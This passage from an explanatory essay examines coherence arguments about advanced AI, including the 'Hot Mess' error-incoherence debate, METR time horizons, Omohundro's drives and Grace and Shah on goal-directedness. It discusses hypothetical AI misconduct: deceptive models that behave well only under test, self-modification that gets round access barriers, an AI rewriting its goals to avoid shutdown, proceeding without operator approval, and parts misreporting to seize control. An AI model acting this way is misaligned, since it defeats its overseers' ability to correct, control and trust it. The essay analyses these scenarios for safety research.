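3. They trained models of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, written out as a string of digits.
4. They let each model walk 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 starting points, and measured where it ended up. Bias was the distance from the bottom to the average end point, and variance was the scatter of the end points.

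Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably. If the same is true of advanced AI, it would fail more often because it makes mistakes while pursuing the right goal than because it competently pursues a wrong one.

That is a lot to infer from this experiment. The models always took the highest-probability step, so the same starting point would always have led to the same path. The variance therefore measures how much the end point depends on the starting point, whereas in the other experiments it measures how much repeated attempts at the same task differ.

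The bias is also hard to interpret. The smaller models got stuck partway down, which counts as bias even though they weren't pursuing a different goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias caused by lack of ability is not the kind people worry about in misaligned AI. He concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

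### Whether this is the coherence that matters

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", the original name for error-incoherence. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent doesn't pursue anything effectively. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, yet its error-incoherence is close to 1 because almost all its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

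Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is often the best strategy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time. Researchers measuring the variance in those moves would count this as inconsistency, even though no opponent can exploit it.

Error-incoherence is also different from incoherence among preferences, among parts or over time. Imagine an agent that picks a different wrong goal at the start of each attempt and pursues it to the end. Its errors would vary between attempts, but it would be coherent over time within each one, and could do a great deal of harm. One commenter thought such an agent would be unstable, because it might choose a new goal partway through if it lost track of what it had been doing. One of the study's authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency"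 as a more precise name for what they had studied. This author also accepted that other kinds of coherence matter for alignment, including whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent.

RobertM also criticised the abstract's claim that in several settings "larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". He considered it technically true but selective. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth. After another commenter challenged him, he accepted that he had overstated how often larger models did better.

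Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post announcing the paper, which he said had been hasty and partly sloppy, but he defended the paper itself. He said that two of its three comparisons, the survey and the experiment with imitated optimisers, show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence, while the third is mixed. But the third is the only comparison of real language models. His overall conclusion was more modest than that. He argued that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, that longer tasks reliably make them less coherent, and that smarter models will be given longer tasks. This is a reasonable inference, though it would be stronger if someone repeated the measurements on current models.

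Hägele and colleagues also replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" in the blog post. In the post, they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. The revised paper also uses the term "error-incoherence".

They still disagree with their critics about what the results imply for the danger from AI. RobertM argued that the study assumes there are no deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits the framework, because it consistently brings about an outcome we don't want and would therefore have high bias. The tests would show that bias if they included the situations in which the model stops pretending. Otherwise, its only visible errors might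 be ordinary, scattered mistakes.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that high variance would be reassuring even in a powerful system, because any unintended goal would differ between copies and over time. Copies with different goals would find it harder to work together against people. But the study measured variation in answers and test results, and a model's answers can vary while its goals stay the same.

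*The Hot Mess of AI* itself identifies an important exception. Developers may train a model towards an objective that differs from the one they intended. As the model becomes more capable, its scatter and its deviations from the training objective could both shrink towards zero, leaving only the difference between the two objectives. Its failures would then be consistent, like the sham accounts that Wells Fargo's sales goals encouraged. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks contained little of this problem, so their results are weak evidence of how common it will be. They conclude that research on badly specified objectives should receive relatively more attention.

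Scattered errors can have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes models that lose track of important information during a long task, models that never look for it, and models whose values are wrong for the situation. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the information just before the model makes a harmful choice. If it then chooses well, it had probably lost track. They could also prompt it to ask for more information before a risky step, to see whether it had failed to check. If neither helps, its values are the likelier cause. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter in long attempts, but nobody had tested this when the post was published.

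### Relative and absolute coherence

A commenter on RobertM's post proposed separating two meanings of "coherence". Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can coordinate towards one end.

An agent can gain absolute coherence while losing relative coherence. The commenter thought Google was less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can now do far more. Similarly, someone who skims a mathematics textbook may learn to solve its exercises without connecting the new theorems to anything else she knows. She would then be better at mathematics, but her knowledge would be less integrated.

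Relative coherence is close to coherence among parts. An agent lacks it if a different arrangement would serve its parts better. For example, the woman at the party lacks it when she settles for half a glass of wine, which pleases neither side of her. The survey's question about self-undermining behaviour seems to have been about relative coherence. Arguments that advanced AI could overpower people depend more on absolute coherence.

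Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated this objection in 2023. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly

total capability × the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently

so an agent can become more effective even as the fraction falls. Suppose a firm of ten people achieves 90% of what its staff could achieve together, while a firm of 10,000 achieves only 50%. If potential output grows in proportion to staff, the large firm wastes a greater share of its potential but still produces over 500 times as much. Several commenters therefore thought that a system could be a hot mess and still be dangerous. People don't need perfectly consistent goals to destroy an anthill, and the ants would gain nothing by being better organised for their size.

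Like Bales, another commenter thought that removing inconsistencies may not be worth the effort. A powerful agent may therefore tolerate much internal conflict if it can limit the damage. On this view, greater intelligence could make relative coherence less necessary, at least for agents with modest goals.

### Evidence from long tasks

One commenter found it hard to believe that AI was becoming less coherent while companies were competing on the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *Task-Completion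 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

These figures are uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A correction that METR described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which affects the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 above. But even a 20% cut would leave that figure more than four times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

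The trend is good evidence that absolute coherence is growing, because a model usually can't complete a task of several hours unless most of its steps serve the same end. It is weaker evidence about whether models have goals of their own or would keep the same goal from task to task, because a long horizon only shows that a model can keep working towards a goal someone gives it.

Longer horizons are also compatible with rising error-incoherence. Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. With a horizon of h minutes, it then completes a task of t minutes with probability

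2^(−t/h)

A model with a 60-minute horizon would complete a four-hour task about 6% of the time, and one with a 320-minute horizon about 59% of the time. If success is a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it would rise from 0.06 for the first model to 0.59 for the second. The second model's errors would be far less consistent, although it would be nearly ten times as likely to complete the task.

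## An AI that can revise its own preferences

The language models in the "hot mess" studies had no way to correct their own inconsistency. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its design, would make itself more coherent.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument concerns a system that pursues some goal, understands how it works and can change its own software or hardware. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, reasons roughly as follows:

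1. Everything a system does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). For almost any goal, having more of these helps.
2. An inconsistent system has vulnerabilities, which are situations in which it uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return.
3. A system with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility.
4. A system that can examine and change itself has an incentive to find its vulnerabilities and remove them.
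5. It will therefore rewrite itself until it comes close to maximising a single utility function.

Omohundro gives the example of a man whose preferences among three cities form a cycle, so he wastes time and fuel driving from one to the next. Unlike the pizza customer, he loses out without anyone exploiting him.

Other vulnerabilities involve bets. Suppose a man thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. He considers $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the first horse wins, and for the same kind of ticket on the second. If he buys both, he pays $12 and gets back $10 whichever horse wins. Omohundro thinks these vulnerabilities matter more than cycles, because most real decisions involve uncertainty.

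Step 3 is the coherence argument, with the gaps that Bales and Thornley found in it. Step 4 is Omohundro's own contribution. He once watched a bird mistake its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and fly into it for hours, every day for a month. Evolution would have corrected this if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only removes inconsistencies that cause trouble in situations that arise. Competitors likewise create pressure to fix only the weaknesses they exploit. A self-improving system could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. This partly answers Bales's objection that an AI may never meet anyone able to money-pump it. However, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that the system will remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

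The system also has to decide what to preserve. If a modification accidentally changes its goals, all its later actions may be bad by its present standards. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, therefore expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If a goal is only implicit in a complicated program, later modifications are unlikely to preserve it. He expects the system to protect its utility function once it is explicit. He doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by denying the system access to its own code, since it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing itself, it might build a second system to run the improved program.

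*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, an online post, questions this step. Omohundro's own example of a chess robot that counts its wins shows one difficulty. If the robot's utility function is to maximize this count, it can stop playing and just increase the number. Omohundro advises designers to define utility by what they want to happen in the world. But suppose they never wrote down a goal, and the robot has to work one out from its own program. If it has only ever been able to raise the count by winning, "win games" and "raise the count" fit its past behaviour equally well. Making its goal explicit means choosing between the two, so the robot may end up with a goal its designers never intended.

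Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, also argues that such a system would divide any resource among its parts so that a little more of it would bring the same benefit to each. For example, suppose one program takes 100/s seconds to run when it has s units of memory, another takes 400/s seconds, and they have 30 units to share. With 15 units each, they take 33.3 seconds in total. With 10 for the first and 20 for the second, they take 30 seconds, the lowest possible total. An extra unit would then save about one second in either program.

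This calculation is easy because the programs have no wants of their own and only total running time matters. Omohundro notes that a system is often irrational as a whole because two or more of its parts, each rational by itself, conflict. The court with three consistent judges had this problem. To balance resources between parts like these, the system would first need a measure of what is good for the whole.

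### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence doesn't imply the pursuit of goals in the world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that just lies on the ground and twitches. We can give it the following utility function:

u(history) = 1 if the creature makes exactly the twitches it does in fact make in each situation, and 0 otherwise

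The creature always gets a utility of 1, so it maximises expected utility. A utility function can be built this way for any behaviour, including that of Bales's agent, which paid to trade fruit in a circle. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an AI will gather resources or resist being switched off.

In a comment under Grace's post, Shah said he was attacking the argument that a superintelligent AI will satisfy the four axioms, will therefore maximise expected utility, and so will pursue dangerous subgoals. He accepted that the argument works for an agent that cares about reasonably simple things, but denied that principles of rationality can show that an intelligent system must care about anything. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies a store of specialist knowledge, would not care about anything.

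Omohundro's argument avoids this mistake because he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect that AI will have goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

### Pressure towards coherence

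Grace replied to Shah that coherence arguments can change how likely a behaviour is without ruling any behaviour out. Grace also argued that they apply to an agent's actual preferences, so an outsider can't show that the agent is free of conflict just by inventing a utility function that fits its behaviour.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is enjoying a chat. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Unlike the first couple, they have a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

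The same can be true of a machine. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program wants a good membership and more money for its user, rather than this exact sequence of deals, it has a reason to revise how it weighs quality against money, because it weighs them differently in each comparison.

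Grace expects a system that revises itself in this way to resemble its earlier self, but with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of 12 than to start wanting a particular sequence of trades. She also expects it to pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer works for an outcome one day and against it the next. Few systems would end up like the creature that twitches, since most would start out caring about ordinary things such as money.

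Some odd preferences would survive self-revision. A system that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is consistent and has no internal reason to change. But if its owner won't pay more than $13 for a ball and the system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the system.

In the comments, Shah largely agreed with Grace that a system with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to develop strong and consistent ones. Neither knew how strong this effect is. Shah still doubted the earlier inference that an intelligent system will have any goals at all.

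Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought they were both missing the main problem. He said that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent, with all its internal machinery, to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from enough damage, but this doesn't show that real people have health points. Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if similar theorems showed doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would do harm, because the concept includes nothing about cells or tissues. Omohundro's argument is about how an AI would revise itself, and on this view expected utility may be a poor guide to that, even if it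 is useful for predicting the AI's choices.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the primary author, draws a weaker conclusion than Omohundro. It says that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, but that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. For a system to change itself for this reason, it must meet roughly four conditions:

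- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of the loss motivates it to become more coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The first condition can be hard to meet because a system with 1,000 options must compare 499,500 pairs to be sure that its preferences contain no cycle, and most real options are combinations of many smaller ones. The second condition means that a system may knowingly leave an inconsistency alone if the loss is unlikely. The fourth condition often fails for people, and developers largely control whether it holds for AI.

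Like Bales, Grace expects some pressure toward coherence from developers and competition. Human evolution suggests that such pressures can be weak, since people still make Allais' choices after hundreds of thousands of years. But Grace cautions against inferring much from this, because computers have quickly acquired abilities that people took far longer to develop, and how hard it is for an agent to become coherent depends on its means of changing itself.

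### Three ways to break a cycle

Even strong pressure towards coherence leaves open what the system will want afterwards. Suppose an AI that is working on a project prefers

- carrying on (A) to waiting for a human's approval (B), because waiting is slow
- waiting (B) to shutting down (C), because it can resume later
- shutting down (C) to carrying on without permission (A).

Reversing any one of these preferences breaks the cycle, and each repair produces a different ranking:

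| Preference reversed | New ranking | What the AI does if it can choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | waits for approval |
| B over C | C, A, B | shuts down |
| C over A | A, B, C | carries on |

Each repair changes one preference and keeps two, so the AI can't choose between them by changing as little as possible. (The other three possible rankings each require two reversals.) It could instead ask which repaired version of itself it prefers. If it cares only about what each version would do, it is choosing between waiting, shutting down and carrying on. Its preferences about those are the ones it is trying to repair, so its preferences between the repairs also form a cycle.

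It might compare two repairs and then compare the winner with the third, in which case the repair it considers last always wins. If it starts with "carry on" and "wait", "carry on" wins but then loses to "shut down". If it starts with "wait" and "shut down", "wait" wins but then loses to "carry on". The court that voted on its questions one at a time had a similar problem, but a court can reopen a question. The AI will endorse its new ranking once it has adopted it. An outsider who controlled the order could therefore choose the AI's values, and the AI would not want to change them back.

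The AI may have more information than these three preferences. If it would give up a lot to get its way in the first two comparisons and very little in the third, it makes sense to reverse the third. But this requires measuring all three strengths on a common scale, which inconsistent agents often lack. The AI could also examine the reasons for its preferences, which here are speed, the chance to resume later and respect for permission. If it has a settled view about which matters most, it can use that view to guide the repair, but the reasons may conflict in the same way as the preferences.

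Grace accepts that there may be no well-defined right way to correct one's own incoherent preferences, and that what a system does will probably depend on its design. The same problem affects her more optimistic example of the red balls. Valuing a red ball at 12 blue ones is no more coherent than valuing it at 11 or 14, but the choice changes what the system does. If offered a red ball for 13 blue ones, a system that settled on 14 would accept, while one that settled on 12 would refuse.

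So even if Omohundro is right that a self-improving AI will become coherent, we can't infer which of its conflicting preferences will survive. In this example, one of the three repairs produces an AI that ignores its operators. To avoid this, developers would have to influence the repair or remove the cycle themselves before the AI can.

### Whether the system has a reason to change

It isn't obvious that an inconsistent agent has more reason to become more coherent than less coherent. AI Impacts' third condition allows for an agent that notices a loss and concludes that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges it liked. The pizza customer's penny was a needless loss according to one of her preferences, but each step was an improvement according to the other three. We can conclude that she should make her preferences coherent only if we give the first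 preference more authority than the others.

One inconsistency can spread through an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If it has $10, it can buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1 without objecting to either trade, so by its own comparisons $9 is as good as $10. It can repeat this, or trade in the opposite direction, so every sum of money is as good as every other. The same applies to anything it values in money. An agent whose preferences imply this can justify almost any revision, including one that makes it less coherent.

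In practice, people whose preferences are slightly inconsistent don't act as if they were indifferent to everything, just as people with contradictory beliefs don't believe every claim that follows from a contradiction. They also seem to become more coherent over time, possibly because they hold some preferences, such as not losing money for nothing, more firmly than the comparisons between options that led to the loss.

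An AI might do the same, and there is an argument that it should. A series of choices that uses up resources and leaves the AI where it started is bad by all three rankings in the table, so whichever one the AI adopted, it would judge that stopping the cycle was an improvement. But this argument only supports adopting some ranking, not any particular one. If the losses are small, an AI that judged by the ranking A, B, C might prefer staying inconsistent to adopting B, C, A, which puts its favourite last. If each ranking belongs to a different part of the AI and each part has a veto, the cycle may remain.

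### Parts that compete for control

Some people think any sufficiently complex mind will be too divided to pursue a single goal, and that we should therefore worry less about a single-minded superintelligence. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory that Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed.

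Internal division is an obstacle, but people and organisations still often act as if they had unified goals. People also differ in how unified they are. Trauma can leave someone more divided, while therapy and some kinds of meditation can help. Designers of an artificial mind might be able to reproduce what those practices achieve.

Some human inconsistency may also have been useful. If a group punishes people for a certain desire, they benefit from suppressing the desire in company and acting on it when they can get away with it. Grace likewise suggests that hypocrisy may benefit social animals. Whether AI acquires similar conflicts may depend on how developers train it. A system trained for one objective might have no such incentive, while one that learned among competing agents might have nearly as strong an incentive as people do. A chatbot that has to give an acceptable answer to every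 question may fall somewhere in between, because acceptable answers can contradict each other.

A complex mind also has to decide how much priority to give each of its parts. In people, hunger, fatigue and fear change the balance. Evolution found a workable balance by trial and error, yet many people still suffer from serious mental illness. The best balance depends on the environment, so designers can't simply calculate it, and tests in a simulation may mislead them if the simulation differs too much from the real world.

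This creates a problem for a system that is supposed to repair itself. Suppose the part that plans new technology becomes absorbed in theoretical details that no longer serve any purpose. Even if the other parts detect that it is wasting time, they can stop it only if they can change the priorities. But that ability gives each part an incentive to take control of the priorities and keep itself in charge.

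The two programs that share 30 units of memory show how this can happen. Suppose the first program optimizes only its own speed and reports a running time of 400/s seconds when the true time is 100/s. An honest allocator would then give each program 15 units. The first program would finish in 6.7 seconds instead of 10, but the combined time would rise from 30 seconds to 33.3. Omohundro's method of balancing resources therefore works only if the parts report honestly or the system can check their reports. Contracts between the parts could help, but something would have to enforce them.

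The first superintelligent AI might therefore be too divided to carry out a plan as complicated as taking over the world. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers will build many systems, and AI could probably become far more unified than people. Designers can copy a mind, change one part and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person. The evidence on current systems is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles. But those models hadn't chosen to revise themselves, and counting cycles doesn't show whether a model's parts are competing for control.

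### An AI that constrains its later self

Omohundro expects an AI to protect its utility function because keeping the function is usually the best way to maximise it. He allows three exceptions. An AI might have an odd utility function that concerns the function stored inside it, such as a preference for the stored value to be zero. It might delete parts of the function that it doesn't expect to need, if storing them takes a lot of resources. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, so that they believe it will retaliate even when doing so harms it.

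The third exception is more general than revenge. Suppose the programmers of an AI that wants only to make paperclips are about to switch it off. It could promise to take their welfare into account, but it knows it would break the promise later. If it rewrites its utility function to give their welfare some weight, they have a reason to leave it running, and it will still make some paperclips. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) similarly suggests that criminal systems might agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid incarceration. A perfectly coherent AI may therefore change its goals because doing so serves the goals it has now.

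An AI whose preferences change over time has another reason to revise them. Miller and Yampolskiy's *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that knows it will disagree with what its future self will want to do. The paper argues that such an AGI isn't necessarily irrational, and that it might try to modify its future self's preferences or constrain its decisions. Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't act on the wish to stay on the Sirens' island, but an AI that could edit itself might remove the wish instead.

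An AI that can revise its own preferences could make its plans consistent without becoming an exponential discounter. Suppose it discounts as Ainslie's curve predicts, with a k of 0.25 a day. Today it will wait until tomorrow only for a benefit more than 25% larger, but it would choose a benefit in 21 days over one in 20 if the later one were more than about 4% larger. The rewrite that best serves its present preferences would fix the weight it now gives each calendar date. Its plans would then be consistent, because on day 20 it would still wait a day for anything more than about 4% larger. Like the eldest brother in Strotz's family, it would indulge itself now and bind its later selves to be more patient.

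The result depends on when the AI changes its preferences. Suppose it can have 50 units on day 20 or 100 units on day 30. If it rewrites itself today, it will wait for the 100. If it can't rewrite itself until day 20, it will give extra weight to the immediate reward and take the 50. Both rewrites produce a coherent AI that won't later want to undo the change. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that time inconsistency makes it harder to align an AGI with humanity's values. For example, developers might have to know when the AI will first be able to rewrite itself and what it will want then.
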